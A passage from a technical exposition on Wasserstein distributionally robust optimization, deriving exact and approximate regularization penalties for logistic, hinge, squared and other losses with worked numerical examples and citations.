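To show that the worst case comes arbitrarily close to this bound, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues take a small mass m from one data point and move its output by r/m, which uses the whole budget. The average loss then rises by r times the average slope of ℓ over the distance moved. Because ℓ is convex, its slope never decreases from left to right, so its steepest slope is the limit at one of the two ends of the line. If the mass moves towards that end, the average slope tends to L as m shrinks, and the rise tends to Lr.

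For logistic loss, L is 1 and the steep end is on the left. With a single data point at output 2 and r = 0.5, the bound on the rise is 0.5:

| Share of the mass moved | Change in output | New output | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.074 |
| 1/10 | 5 | −3 | 0.292 |
| 1/100 | 50 | −48 | 0.479 |
| 1/1,000 | 500 | −498 | 0.498 |

The penalty does not depend on the data because the construction moves mass so far out that its starting point no longer matters.

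Whether some distribution attains the bound depends on the data. If a training point lies on the steepest part of the loss, as any point with output below 1 does under the hinge loss, moving it further attains the bound exactly. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) proves that no worst-case distribution exists when the loss is less steep than L at every training point. This is always true of logistic regression, because the slope of its loss approaches 1 but never reaches it.

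Common losses that meet the conditions include these, with t = y − bᵀx in the regression models:

| Model | Loss at output t | L |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−t)) | 1 |
| Support vector machine | max(0, 1 − t) | 1 |
| Support vector regression | max(0, \|t\| − h) | 1 |
| Huber regression | t²/2 up to \|t\| = h, then h\|t\| − h²/2 | h |
| Quantile regression at level τ | τt if t > 0, (1 − τ)\|t\| if t < 0 | larger of τ and 1 − τ |

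The upper bound holds for any Lipschitz loss, but equality can fail if the loss is not convex. For example, a loss capped at 1 has a worst-case value of at most 1, while the formula grows without limit in ε. Equality holds for convex losses and, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), also for a non-convex loss if its average slope, measured from some fixed point out to infinity, reaches the Lipschitz constant in the limit.

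### The proof through a price on movement

The papers themselves prove these results by duality, a method that also handles movable labels and squared loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, replaced the search over distributions with a search over a single number, λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price per unit of movement:

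worst-case value = minimum over λ of λε + (1/N) Σ maximum over z of [ℓ(βᵀz) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖].

For a given λ, the adversary moves each data point to maximise the loss minus λd, where d is the distance moved. A move of length d raises a Lipschitz loss by at most L‖β‖∗d. If λ is at least L‖β‖∗, no move increases this difference, so every data point stays where it is. If λ is smaller, the difference grows without limit as a point moves further in the steepest direction, so the maximum is infinite. The best λ is therefore L‖β‖∗, which gives the formula.

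### Fixed and movable labels

The exact norm penalty on a classifier depends on an assumption about the labels. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues define the distance between two data points as the distance between their inputs, plus κ if their labels differ. For logistic regression, the penalty is exactly ε‖β‖∗ when κ is infinite, which means that no distribution in the ball can change a label.

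With a finite κ, the adversary can also flip labels. For logistic loss, flipping the label of a point with output t changes the output to −t and raises the loss by exactly t. The 2015 paper gives the worst-case value for this case:

minimum over λ ≥ ‖β‖∗ of λε + average loss + (1/N) Σ max(0, tᵢ − κλ).

Suppose four training points have outputs 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, with ‖β‖∗ = 1, κ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The worst-case loss is 0.1 above the average loss if the labels are fixed. If the labels can change, the adversary can use the whole budget to flip the label on a mass of 0.1 at the point with output 5, which raises the loss by 0.5. This increase depends on the largest output in the data, so it is not an exact penalty.

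Flipping a label raises the loss by t/κ per unit of transport distance, while moving an input raises it by at most ‖β‖∗. Flipping therefore raises the loss more only if t/‖β‖∗ exceeds κ. Since t/‖β‖∗ is the distance from a correctly classified point to the classifier's boundary, the norm penalty remains exact if every such point lies within κ of the boundary. Otherwise the adversary flips the labels of the points that the model classifies most confidently.

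In regression, a finite κ changes the norm in the penalty, but the penalty is still added to the expected loss. If changing the response y by one unit has transport cost κ, the dual norm of the weight vector (1, −b) is the larger of ‖b‖∗ and 1/κ. All slope vectors b with ‖b‖∗ below 1/κ therefore receive the same penalty, and if the unpenalised fit has such slopes, the robust fit is the same.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider the fixed-label assumption hard to defend. In regression it requires every response in every distribution in the ball to occur in the training data, and in classification it requires the recorded labels to be free of errors. They therefore recommend a finite κ. The standard norm penalty protects only against errors in the inputs, so a user who worries about mislabelled data needs the longer formula.

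### Squared loss: infinite at order 1, the square-root lasso at order 2

Squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows with the error. Its worst case over an order-1 ball is infinite, as the earlier example of one millionth of the mass moving 500,000 units showed. Over long moves, the loss grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the distance, so no finite dual multiplier can offset it. For the Huber loss, the penalty hε‖β‖∗ is finite for every threshold h, but it grows without bound as h rises and the loss approaches half the squared error.

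In a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius r, probability mass m can move a distance of up to r/m^(1/p). If the loss grows like |t|^s, this move can raise the expected loss by about r^s m^(1 − s/p), which grows without bound as m shrinks if s is greater than p. Squared loss therefore needs an order of at least 2 for the worst-case expected loss to be finite. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) excludes lower orders for this reason.

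At order 2, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that with fixed responses

worst-case mean square = (√M + ε‖b‖∗)²,

where M is the mean square error on the training data. If the responses can move too, and the same norm measures the movement of the whole data point, the dual norm of (1, −b) replaces ‖b‖∗.

Their proof again uses a price, γ, this time per unit of squared distance. Moving a data point with error t by a distance d gains at most (|t| + ‖b‖∗d)² − γd². If γ is at most ‖b‖∗², the gain from a nonzero error is unlimited. If γ is higher, the best move gives t²γ/(γ − ‖b‖∗²). Averaging over the data leaves a problem in one variable:

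minimum over γ > ‖b‖∗² of γε² + Mγ/(γ − ‖b‖∗²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives γ = ‖b‖∗² + ‖b‖∗√M/ε, and substituting this value gives the square above.

For example, suppose the root-mean-square error √M is 3, ‖b‖∗ is 2 and ε is 0.1. The optimal dual multiplier is 4 + 60 = 64, and the worst-case mean square is 0.64 + 9 × 64/60 = 10.24, which is 3.2². The worst case enlarges every error by a fifteenth, a much milder change than sending a vanishing mass to infinity.

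If the size of an input change is its largest absolute coordinate, the dual norm is ‖b‖₁ and the robust problem amounts to minimising √M + ε‖b‖₁. This is the square-root lasso, which *Square-Root Lasso* (Belloni and colleagues, 2010) had proposed for unrelated statistical reasons. Xu and colleagues had also obtained this objective from column-wise disturbances, with c = ε√N.

### What the root form means for tuning

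Most software fits the standard lasso, which adds the penalty to M rather than √M. The weights that minimise √M + ε‖b‖∗ also minimise M + λ‖b‖∗, where λ is 2ε times the root-mean-square error of the fitted model. The factor of 2√M arises because the derivative of √M is the derivative of M divided by 2√M. If the fitted model's error is 3 and ε is 0.1, λ is 0.6. If the error on another data set is 0.3, the same radius gives λ = 0.06.

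The simplest case has one feature, scaled to have mean square 1. The standard lasso moves the least-squares slope towards zero by λ/2, however noisy the data are. The square-root lasso moves it by ε times the fitted error, so noisier data get more shrinkage at the same ε. The slope moves by 0.3 in the first data set and by 0.03 in the second.

Belloni and colleagues wanted a penalty level that does not depend on the noise, and the square-root lasso has one. The right λ for the standard lasso is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which the user has to guess or estimate in a preliminary fit.

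Blanchet and colleagues used the robust formulation to choose that level. They looked for the smallest radius at which, with probability 1 − α, the true weights are optimal for at least one distribution in the ball. This is a weaker requirement than having the true distribution in the ball, and the radius can shrink like 1/√N. For d features they recommend

ε = π/(π − 2) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d))/√N

under standard regularity conditions. With 1,000 examples, 100 features and α = 0.05, this is about 0.30. With 1,000 features it is about 0.35. In their experiments it performed about as well as cross-validation, which has to refit the model for many values of the penalty.

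The two forms give the same models as the penalty varies, so the difference between them matters little to a user who tunes by cross-validation. It matters to someone who reuses a penalty value on another data set or reads a lasso fit as a robustness guarantee, because the radius implied by a standard lasso fit is λ divided by twice its error. For example, λ = 0.6 implies a radius of 0.1 if the error is 3 and 0.3 if the error is 1.

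The conversion fails when the robust model fits the training data perfectly, which can happen when there are more weights than data points. The error and the corresponding λ are then both zero, and the many models that fit perfectly all minimise the unpenalised mean square. Stefansson and colleagues show that, for small radii, the root form still selects the perfectly fitting model with the smallest norm.

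A similar conversion applies to the support vector machine, which usually has a squared penalty c‖β‖₂². Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that their robust problem does not produce this penalty directly. If nonzero weights β̂ minimise the average hinge loss plus ε‖β‖₂, they also minimise the average hinge loss plus c‖β‖₂² with c = ε/(2‖β̂‖₂), so here too the equivalent c is known only after the fit.

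Stefansson and colleagues extended the regression result to every order p from 2 to infinity. In their formula, each data point i has a movement budget dᵢ, and the worst-case mean square is the largest average of (|tᵢ| + dᵢ‖b‖∗)² over budgets whose power mean of order p is at most ε. At order 2, the budgets that attain this maximum are proportional to the errors |tᵢ|, which recovers the square-root lasso. At order infinity, every data point gets the full budget ε, as in adversarial training, where the model trains on inputs that an adversary has shifted by up to a fixed distance.

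If the ten losses of the earlier sections are regression errors and ε‖b‖∗ = 0.5, the worst-case mean square is 19.8 at order 2 and 18.45 at order infinity. The worst-case root mean square exceeds the empirical one by 0.5 at order 2, as the root form requires, but by only 0.35 at order infinity, where the gap depends on the data. Squared loss therefore has no exact penalty at orders above 2, even though its worst case remains finite. Belloni and colleagues wanted a penalty level that does not depend on the noise, and Stefansson and colleagues proved that this property still holds at every order from 2 upwards.

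## Approximate penalties for nonlinear models and restricted data, from 2017

The projection identity behind the exact penalties requires the model's output to be linear in the data and the data to be free to take any value. Neural networks do not have linear outputs, and many features have a limited range or only a few possible values. For a nonlinear model, adding a penalty usually still approximates the worst-case value at small radii, but the penalty depends on how steep the loss is at the data points. Restricting the data only removes distributions from the ball, so the unrestricted penalty remains an upper bound, though sometimes a very loose one.

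### A penalty on the gradient

Let f(z) be the loss of a fixed model at the data point z. Its gradient ∇f(z) lists how fast the loss changes as each coordinate of the data point changes. (Training algorithms use a different gradient, with respect to the weights.) For smooth losses, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved that

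worst-case E[f(Z)] ≈ E[f(Z)] under F₀ + ε (E‖∇f(Z)‖∗^q under F₀)^(1/q),

with an error that vanishes faster than ε.

The argument is the same as for spectral risk measures, with gradient norms in place of the weights ψ. If data point i moves a short distance dᵢ in the direction that increases its loss fastest, the loss rises by about gᵢdᵢ, where gᵢ is the dual norm of the gradient at that point. The average rise is largest when the distances are proportional to gᵢ^(q−1), and it then equals ε times the L^q norm of the gᵢ.

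Suppose four data points have gradient norms 0, 1, 1 and 4. The factor multiplying ε is their average, 1.5, for Wasserstein order infinity and their root mean square, 2.12, for order 2. As the order falls towards 1, the factor approaches the largest norm, 4, because the adversary can concentrate the movement on the steepest point.

For a linear model, the gradient is the slope of ℓ at the output times β, so the penalty is ε‖β‖∗ times a factor that depends on the data. For squared loss at order 2, the penalty equals 2√M ε‖b‖∗, where M is the mean square error. This is the cross term of the exact formula (√M + ε‖b‖∗)², so the approximation omits only ε²‖b‖∗². In the example of the ten losses with an output ball of radius 0.5, the approximation gives an increase of 3.95, compared with a true increase of 4.2.

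### How large the error is

Many common losses have kinks, points where the slope jumps. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022) extended the result to such losses and called the factor multiplying ε the variation of the loss. For orders above 1, they proved that the error is of order ε^min(2,p), plus a term for data points near a kink. Their conditions for finite p are roughly these:

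- Between kinks, the gradient changes smoothly.
- Between two points a distance d apart, the gradient changes by at most a constant plus a multiple of d^(p−1).
- The true distribution does not concentrate near the kinks.
- The gradient norm is nowhere a negligible fraction of its L^q norm.
- The radius shrinks like 1/√N with the number of data points.

The condition on the radius limits how far a single data point can move. In an order-2 ball, the adversary can leave all but one of the N points in place and move that one a distance ε√N, which stays bounded only if ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. In an order-infinity ball, no point can move further than ε, so Gao and colleagues need neither this condition nor the one on negligible gradients.

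The exponent min(2,p) cannot be improved for orders p below 2. If f(z) = z^1.5 for z ≥ 0 and all the data are at zero, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty. But the worst-case expected value of f over an order-1.5 ball of radius ε increases by ε^1.5, which is 0.001 at ε = 0.01, ten times ε².

Near a kink the formula can also overestimate the increase in loss. One example is a loss that rises as 2z up to z = 0.5 and then stays at 1, with an order-infinity ball of radius 0.1. At a data point of 0.45 the slope is 2, so the formula predicts an increase of 0.2, but the loss can rise only from 0.9 to 1. If the data do not cluster at the kink, the share of points within ε of it and the error at each are both proportional to ε, so the total error is of order ε².

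Gao and colleagues apply the theorem to a neural network with two layers of weights and an activation function with a kink at zero, assuming bounded inputs and fixed labels. The penalty at order 2 is ε times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the network's inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the error is of order √(d·d₁/N) times the penalty, where d is the number of inputs and d₁ the number of hidden units. With 100 of each, the bound is informative only when N is well above 10,000.

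Before the 2017 paper appeared, researchers had used gradient penalties as heuristics in adversarial training and in training generative networks. The theorem connects these penalties to robust risk minimisation over a Wasserstein ball of a given radius. Unlike a norm of the weights, the gradient penalty depends on the data, so a network with large weights can have a small penalty if its loss is flat around the data.

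### The sensitivity of the optimal value

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, derived the corresponding formula for the optimal value V(ε), the smallest worst-case value over all models. For orders above 1,

V′(0) = the smallest (E‖∇f(Z)‖^q)^(1/q) among the models that are optimal at radius zero.

They also showed that reoptimising the model for the robust problem does not lower the worst-case risk to first order in ε, so for small radii almost all of the penalty remains whatever weights are chosen. In the previous section's regression example, the root-mean-square error is 3, the slope norm is 2 and ε is 0.1, so the worst-case root-mean-square error is 3.2. With one feature of mean square 1, robust training shrinks the slope by about 0.3 but lowers the worst-case error only to 3.185.

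The formula also covers risk measures of the form

minimum over a of a + E[l(g(Z) − a)],

where g is the loss, possibly nonlinear in the data, and l is convex and increasing. CVaR at level α has this form, with l(x) = max(0, x)/(1 − α). If no mass sits exactly at the quantile, where l has its kink, the first-order penalty for CVaR is ε/(1 − α) times the L^q norm of the gradient of g, counted only over the worst 1 − α of outcomes. When g is linear, this reduces to the exact constant (1 − α)^(−1/p).

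Extra knowledge about the distribution lowers the penalty. For example, a call option pays the amount by which an asset's final price exceeds a set level. If today's price is 1 and the probability of ending above that level is 0.3, the sensitivity of the expected payoff at order 2 is √0.3 ≈ 0.55. Pricing theory requires the expected final price to equal today's price. Bartl and colleagues show that restricting the ball to distributions that meet this requirement reduces the sensitivity to √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46.

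For neural networks, they propose the L^q norm of the input gradient as a measure of robustness that does not depend on a particular algorithm for finding adversarial examples. However, it describes only infinitesimal changes, so it can be badly misleading about robustness at a fixed radius.

### A finite penalty with an infinite worst case

Suppose the loss is x⁴, half of the data is at 1 and half at −1, and the ball has order 2 and radius 0.1. The slope 4x³ has size 4 at both points, so the first-order formula gives an increase of 0.4. The true worst-case value is infinite because the loss grows too fast for the order of the ball, as with squared loss over an order-1 ball. Moving one millionth of the mass outward by 100 units stays within the ball and adds about 104 to the average loss, and moving smaller masses farther adds more, without limit.

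The same construction gives an infinite value at any positive radius. Bartl and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that the gradient grow no faster than |x|^(p−1), which means at most linear growth at order 2. At order 4 the root form holds for x⁴. The worst-case value is 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.464, an increase of 0.464, so the first-order estimate of 0.4 is reasonable.

The worst case also becomes finite if the data have a limited range:

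| Permitted range of x | First-order increase | True increase at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.4 | 1.27 |
| −100 to 100 | 0.4 | 102 |
| Unlimited | 0.4 | infinite |

For every finite range, the first-order formula is correct in the limit as ε goes to zero, but a wider range requires a smaller ε for the formula to be accurate. The gradient at the data points contains no information about the loss elsewhere, so it cannot be used to check whether a given ε is small enough.

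Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derived the next term of the expansion. For an expected loss on one-dimensional data it is

(ε²/2) E[f″(Z) T(Z)²],

where T is the first-order worst-case movement, scaled to have L^p norm 1. The proof assumes that the reference has no point masses, which rules out the empirical distribution, and that the slope stays away from zero. It also needs a concavity condition, which holds if the loss is strongly concave on the data, whereas most training losses are convex. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For the mean square of the ten losses, which violates the first and the last, the formula gives ε² = 0.25 at radius 0.5, exactly the term missing from the first-order estimate.

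### Exactness without linearity

Linearity is a convenient route to an exact penalty, but some nonlinear losses have one too. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, write the loss as ψᵖ, where p is the order of the ball, and give sufficient conditions for

(worst-case E[ψᵖ])^(1/p) = (E[ψᵖ] under F₀)^(1/p) + Lε.

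At order 1 this is the additive form, and at higher orders, where ψ must be nonnegative, it is the root form. A condition they call weak Lipschitz makes the right-hand side an upper bound by limiting how steeply ψ can rise from a training point to any other point. A second condition, tightness, ensures that the worst case gets arbitrarily close to that bound.

An example is the distance ψ(z) = ‖z − c‖ from a centre c that the user wants to fit. It is nonlinear in z, but it rises by exactly 1 per unit of movement directly away from c. Moving every data point away from c in proportion to its distance from c reaches the bound, so the worst-case root-mean-square distance is the ordinary one plus ε. Since ε does not depend on c, the robust problem has the same solution as the ordinary problem.

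Chu and colleagues allow more general data spaces and movement costs than earlier exactness results. Their proof does not use duality, and it constructs distributions that come arbitrarily close to the worst case. They apply the result to regression, classification and risk measures. A theorem about expected losses can be applied to a risk measure such as CVaR. The function max(0, x − a)/(1 − α) has maximum slope 1/(1 − α) for every a, so at order 1 its worst-case expectation rises by at most ε‖β‖∗/(1 − α). Minimising over a gives the exact CVaR penalty from portfolio theory as an upper bound.

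### Bounded data

Suppose the data are numbers between 0 and 1, the objective is their mean, and the sample is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If the data could be any real numbers, the worst-case mean would be the sample mean plus ε for every Wasserstein order.

At order 1 this remains correct up to a radius of 0.375, the average distance from the data to the upper limit. Beyond that radius the mean stays at 1. At order 2 the formula fails at every radius, because the unrestricted worst case moves all points up equally and the point at 1 cannot move up. At ε = 0.1, the adversary does best by moving the other three points up by 0.115, which raises the mean by 0.087 instead of 0.1. The first-order formula is also wrong here, since it counts the slope at the point at 1. Bartl and colleagues therefore assume that the reference puts no mass on the boundary of the data range, which is false for images with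 fully black or white pixels.

At order 1 the formula can be wrong even if no data point lies exactly on the boundary. Gao and colleagues (the 2022 paper) take data spread uniformly over [0, 1] and the loss max(0, 1 − θ(1 − z))², which for large θ is zero except close to z = 1. Its steepest slope, 2θ, occurs at z = 1, where no outward movement is possible. The worst case moves all the mass near the upper limit to the limit itself. At ε = 0.02:

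| θ | Penalty from the steepest slope | True increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.18 |

For order 1 they therefore prove a weaker result. With high probability, the true increase lies between η times the penalty and the penalty itself, for some η between 0 and 1.

### Categorical features

In *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022) studied data with categorical features, such as whether a person smokes. They used an order-1 ball in which changing a category has a fixed transport cost. They concluded that robust logistic regression is then not equivalent to a regularised problem with any penalty function of the weights, even when the labels are fixed.

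Like the definition of an exact penalty, this statement is nontrivial only if the same penalty function must work for every data set. The following example confirms the statement under that requirement.

A model has weight 0.5 on a continuous feature x and weight 1 on a binary feature with values −1 and 1. Changing the binary feature has a transport cost of 1, and ε is 0.1. Each of two data sets consists of identical examples with label +1 and binary feature 1.

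| Data set | Output | Loss | Loss after changing the binary feature | Worst-case increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.05 |
| x = −4 | −1 | 1.313 | 3.049 | 0.174 |

In the data set with x = 4, changing the binary feature raises the loss by only 0.26 per unit of transport cost. Moving a tiny mass far along x raises it by almost 0.5 per unit, so the worst-case increase is the usual 0.5ε. With x = −4, changing the binary feature raises the loss by 1.74 per unit, which is more than moving mass along x does. The weights and the radius are the same in both cases, so no function of the weights alone can give both increases.

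The norm penalty on the continuous weights remains exact for some models. Changing the binary feature alters the output by 2 and so raises the logistic loss by at most 2. If the transport cost of this change were 4 or more, the adversary would do at least as well by moving x, and the expected loss would increase by 0.5ε for every data set.

Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, extended the negative result to every non-constant, convex, Lipschitz loss when the data have both continuous and categorical features and the radius is large enough. They also proved that, with a suitable distance, a categorical feature is equivalent to a continuous one confined to the range between its categories, so the failures for categorical and bounded data are closely related.

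Many users would treat the categories as unrestricted numbers and keep the norm penalty. Selvi and colleagues tested this on simulated data with one binary feature, coded −1 and 1, and a true weight of 1. In one example with 250 data points, the worst-case distribution put probability on a feature value of 15,312. Over 2,000 simulated data sets at each sample size, this continuous model shrank the weight so much that the true value lay above the 85% quantile of its estimates. The model that respected the categories did not have this problem at the same radius. Choosing the radius by cross-validation would reduce the harm.

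Without a norm penalty, the robust problem has a set of constraints for every combination of categories, and 20 binary features have about a million combinations. Selvi and colleagues start with few constraints and repeatedly add the one that the current model violates most. To find it, they rank the features by how much changing each one would hurt the model. For each possible number of changes, they need to check only the most harmful changes.

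They compared the methods on 14 public data sets with only categorical features, using 100 random splits into training and test data and choosing the radius by cross-validation. One of their four versions had the lowest test error, or tied for it, on 12 of the 14. On seven of those 12, the improvement over the next best method was statistically significant. The largest gains were modest. On a data set with 267 examples and 22 features, logistic regression with a lasso penalty had an error of 17.8%, while the best robust version, which also included a lasso penalty, had an error of 15.8%. On several larger data sets, the differences were negligible.

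### CVaR of a squared error

Another extension keeps the data unrestricted and applies CVaR to a quadratic loss. Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, studied this problem over an order-2 ball with Euclidean distance. For the loss zᵀQz + 2hᵀz, they showed that the worst-case CVaR at level α equals the minimum over γ of

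γε²/(1 − α) + CVaR under F₀ of [(γZ + h)ᵀ(γI − Q)⁻¹(γZ + h) − γ‖Z‖²],

where γ must exceed every eigenvalue of Q. At level 0, CVaR is the mean, and the mean of a quadratic expression depends only on the mean and covariance of the data. At higher levels the result can depend on the whole distribution.

For the square of a single linear output, one can solve for γ by hand. If C is the CVaR of (βᵀZ)² under the reference and r = ε‖β‖₂, the expression becomes Cγ/(γ − 1) + γr²/(1 − α), and its minimum gives

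√(worst-case CVaR) = √C + (1 − α)^(−1/2) ε‖β‖₂.

This is an exact penalty in the root form, even though C depends on more than the mean and covariance. For example, an output that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does an output that is 0 with probability 0.96 and otherwise 5 or −5 with equal probability. At level 0.9, the CVaR of the square is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. With r = 0.1, the worst-case values are 1.73 and 12.1.

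Earlier work used the Gelbrich distance, which compares only the means and covariances of distributions. A Gelbrich ball of the same radius gives 12.1 for both outputs, because it includes the most heavy-tailed distribution with a given mean and variance. The worst-case distribution in the Wasserstein ball is closer in shape to the data.

When the model predicts several quantities at once, Q usually has several different positive eigenvalues and γ has no such simple solution. Al Taha and Bitar then compute the best linear predictor with a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints.

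They tested it by predicting the next day's 24 hourly prices in PJM, a US electricity market, from 24 load forecasts and their squares. They trained on May and June 2013 and tested on July, which they chose because its price spikes exceeded those in the training data. They compared the CVaR method with the same robust method applied to the mean squared error. At every radius from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, the CVaR method had a lower CVaR at level 0.99 on the test data. It predicted days with large spikes better and ordinary days slightly worse.

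The evidence is limited because July has only 31 days. The worst 1% of a 31-day sample is less than one day, so the reported CVaR is the squared error on the worst day of one month.

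## Which expected losses admit an exact penalty, 2022

Every convex loss with bounded slope has an exact additive penalty over an order-1 ball, and squared loss has the root form over an order-2 ball. Neither theorem covers the hinge loss or its square over an order-2 ball, or logistic regression at any order above 1. Wu and colleagues settled these cases in a 2022 preprint, which *Management Science* published in November 2025. For orders above 1, they listed the convex losses that have each exact form and proved that the lists are complete, so the hinge and logistic losses, which are on neither list, have neither form.

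These results are Theorems 5, 6 and 7 in the 2022 preprint, but later papers cite them under other numbers. For instance, *Conditional Risk Minimization with Side Information* (2025) quotes the first as Theorem 3, so it is safer to identify a cited result by its statement than by its number.

The model is linear except where noted. The projection identity reduces the problem to the scalar output t and an output ball of radius r = ε‖β‖∗.

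### The additive form above order 1

Theorem 5 states that, for every order above 1, including infinity, a convex loss has an exact additive penalty only if it is a straight line or a scaled absolute value, C|t − m| + b.

The absolute value loss admits an exact penalty because every output can move away from m. Shifting each output outward by r raises every loss by Cr. No distribution in the ball raises the expected loss by more, since the slope never exceeds C and the average movement never exceeds r. Regression that minimises the average absolute error therefore has the same norm penalty at every Wasserstein order.

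A reference distribution concentrated at one output t shows why other convex losses fail. Moving all of its mass by r stays within the ball, so an exact penalty Cr means that the loss can never rise faster than C per unit of distance. To raise the expected loss by Cr, the mass must then move an average distance of r, and the loss must rise at rate C the whole way. For orders above 1, the average distance can equal r only if all the mass moves exactly r. If half of it moved 2r and the rest stayed still, the average distance would still be r, but the root-mean-square distance would be 1.41r, which is outside an order-2 ball. So the loss must already have slope C or −C at t.

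The same argument applies at every t. The slope of a convex loss never decreases from left to right, so it either stays constant, which gives a line, or jumps once from −C to C, which gives the absolute value. The argument fails at order 1, where a tiny mass can travel to wherever the loss is steepest, so the slope at t is irrelevant.

Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, proved a more general theorem about losses that depend on the whole data point. For a scalar output, only the same two shapes remain, even when non-convex losses are allowed.

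### The hinge loss, worked at three orders

The table gives the increase in the worst-case average loss for three reference distributions, using the plain hinge max(t, 0) and an output ball of radius 0.1.

| Outputs in the reference | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at −1 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 0.1 | 0.0707 | 0.05 |
| All at 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the order-2 column, an output at −1 must move a full unit before its loss rises. A mass m can move a distance of 0.1/√m, and the best choice is to move a mass of 0.0025 by 2 units, to an output of 1. This raises the average loss by 0.0025, or r²/4. In the second row, the adversary leaves the outputs at −1 alone and uses the whole budget to raise the other half by 0.141. In the third row, all outputs rise by 0.1.

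An additive penalty would need a constant of 0.025 in the first row, 0.707 in the second and 1 in the third, so no single constant fits all three. At order 1 the constant is 1 in every row, as the theorem for Lipschitz losses implies, although no distribution reaches the bound in the first row.

The second row shows what replaces the constant. If a share s of the outputs lies above zero and the others lie well below it, the order-2 increase is r√s for small radii r. For a support vector machine, whose hinge starts at an output of 1, s is the share of training points with a positive loss. The robust objective is then roughly the average hinge loss plus ε‖β‖∗√s. Because s depends on the weights, the order-2 problem, unlike the ordinary norm penalty, favours weights that leave few points with a positive loss.

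Logistic loss fails in the same way. With r = 0.5, the worst-case average loss rises by 0.074 when all the data are at an output of 2, and by 0.452 when they are all at −2. These figures hold at order 2 and above. At order 1 the increase is 0.5 in both cases.

The norm penalty remains an upper bound, because balls of higher order are smaller. Training an ordinary support vector machine with penalty ε‖β‖∗ therefore gives a valid guarantee over the order-2 ball too, but it may be very loose. When all the outputs are −1, the penalty overstates the increase by a factor of 40.

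### The root form and Minkowski's inequality

Theorem 6 concerns an expected p-th-power loss E[ℓ(t)ᵖ] over a ball of the same order p, for finite p above 1. The root form holds if ℓ is a positive multiple of one of these four functions:

- max(t − m, 0), a hinge that rises to the right
- max(m − t, 0), a hinge that rises to the left
- max(|t − m| − h, 0) with h ≥ 0, the insensitive absolute loss, which ignores errors up to h
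- |t − m| + h with h > 0, the absolute value plus a constant

All four are zero or rise at full slope away from every point. None has a flat stretch at a positive height.

The proof uses Minkowski's inequality, which is the triangle inequality for the L^p norm ‖U‖ₚ = (E|U|ᵖ)^(1/p):

‖U + V‖ₚ ≤ ‖U‖ₚ + ‖V‖ₚ.

For p above 1 and nonzero U and V, the two sides are equal only when one variable is a positive multiple of the other.

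Let X₀ be the output under the reference and X the output after movement, and scale ℓ so that its steepest slope is 1. Then ℓ(X) is at most ℓ(X₀) + |X − X₀|. Minkowski's inequality gives

‖ℓ(X)‖ₚ ≤ ‖ℓ(X₀)‖ₚ + ‖X − X₀‖ₚ ≤ ‖ℓ(X₀)‖ₚ + r.

The equality condition indicates that, in the worst case, each output moves in proportion to its own loss. Let k = r/‖ℓ(X₀)‖ₚ, and suppose each output moves by kℓ(X₀) in the direction that raises its loss, so that outputs with zero loss do not move. For each of the four functions, such a direction exists wherever the loss is positive, and the slope along it stays at 1. Every loss is therefore multiplied by 1 + k, and the root rises by exactly r.

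For example, suppose the ten outputs are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, the loss is the insensitive loss with h = 2, the order is 2 and r = 0.5. Only the last three outputs have a positive loss, of 1, 4 and 8. The mean square is 8.1 and its root is 2.846, so k = 0.5/2.846 = 0.176. The worst case moves 3 to 3.18, 6 to 6.70 and 10 to 11.41. This raises the root to 3.346 and the mean square to 11.20.

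If every loss in the reference is zero, k is undefined and the proof needs another construction. Suppose all the data are at −1 and the loss is the squared hinge max(t, 0)². Moving a mass m a distance d, with md² = r², gives a mean squared hinge of r²(1 − 1/d)², which approaches r² as d grows. The root form still holds, but no distribution attains the worst-case value. For the same reference, the plain hinge rose by only r²/4. Squaring the loss makes long moves worthwhile in an order-2 ball, which is why the constant is the same for every reference.

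Wu and colleagues use the theorem to cover several standard methods. Some of them had no robust interpretation of this kind before.

| Method | Loss at output t | Order of the ball | Exact form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares regression | t² | 2 | root |
| Least-squares support vector machine | (1 − t)² | 2 | root |
| Squared-hinge support vector machine | max(0, 1 − t)² | 2 | root |
| Smooth support vector regression | max(0, \|t\| − h)² | 2 | root |
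| Lower partial moment (finance) | max(0, t − c)ᵖ | p | root |
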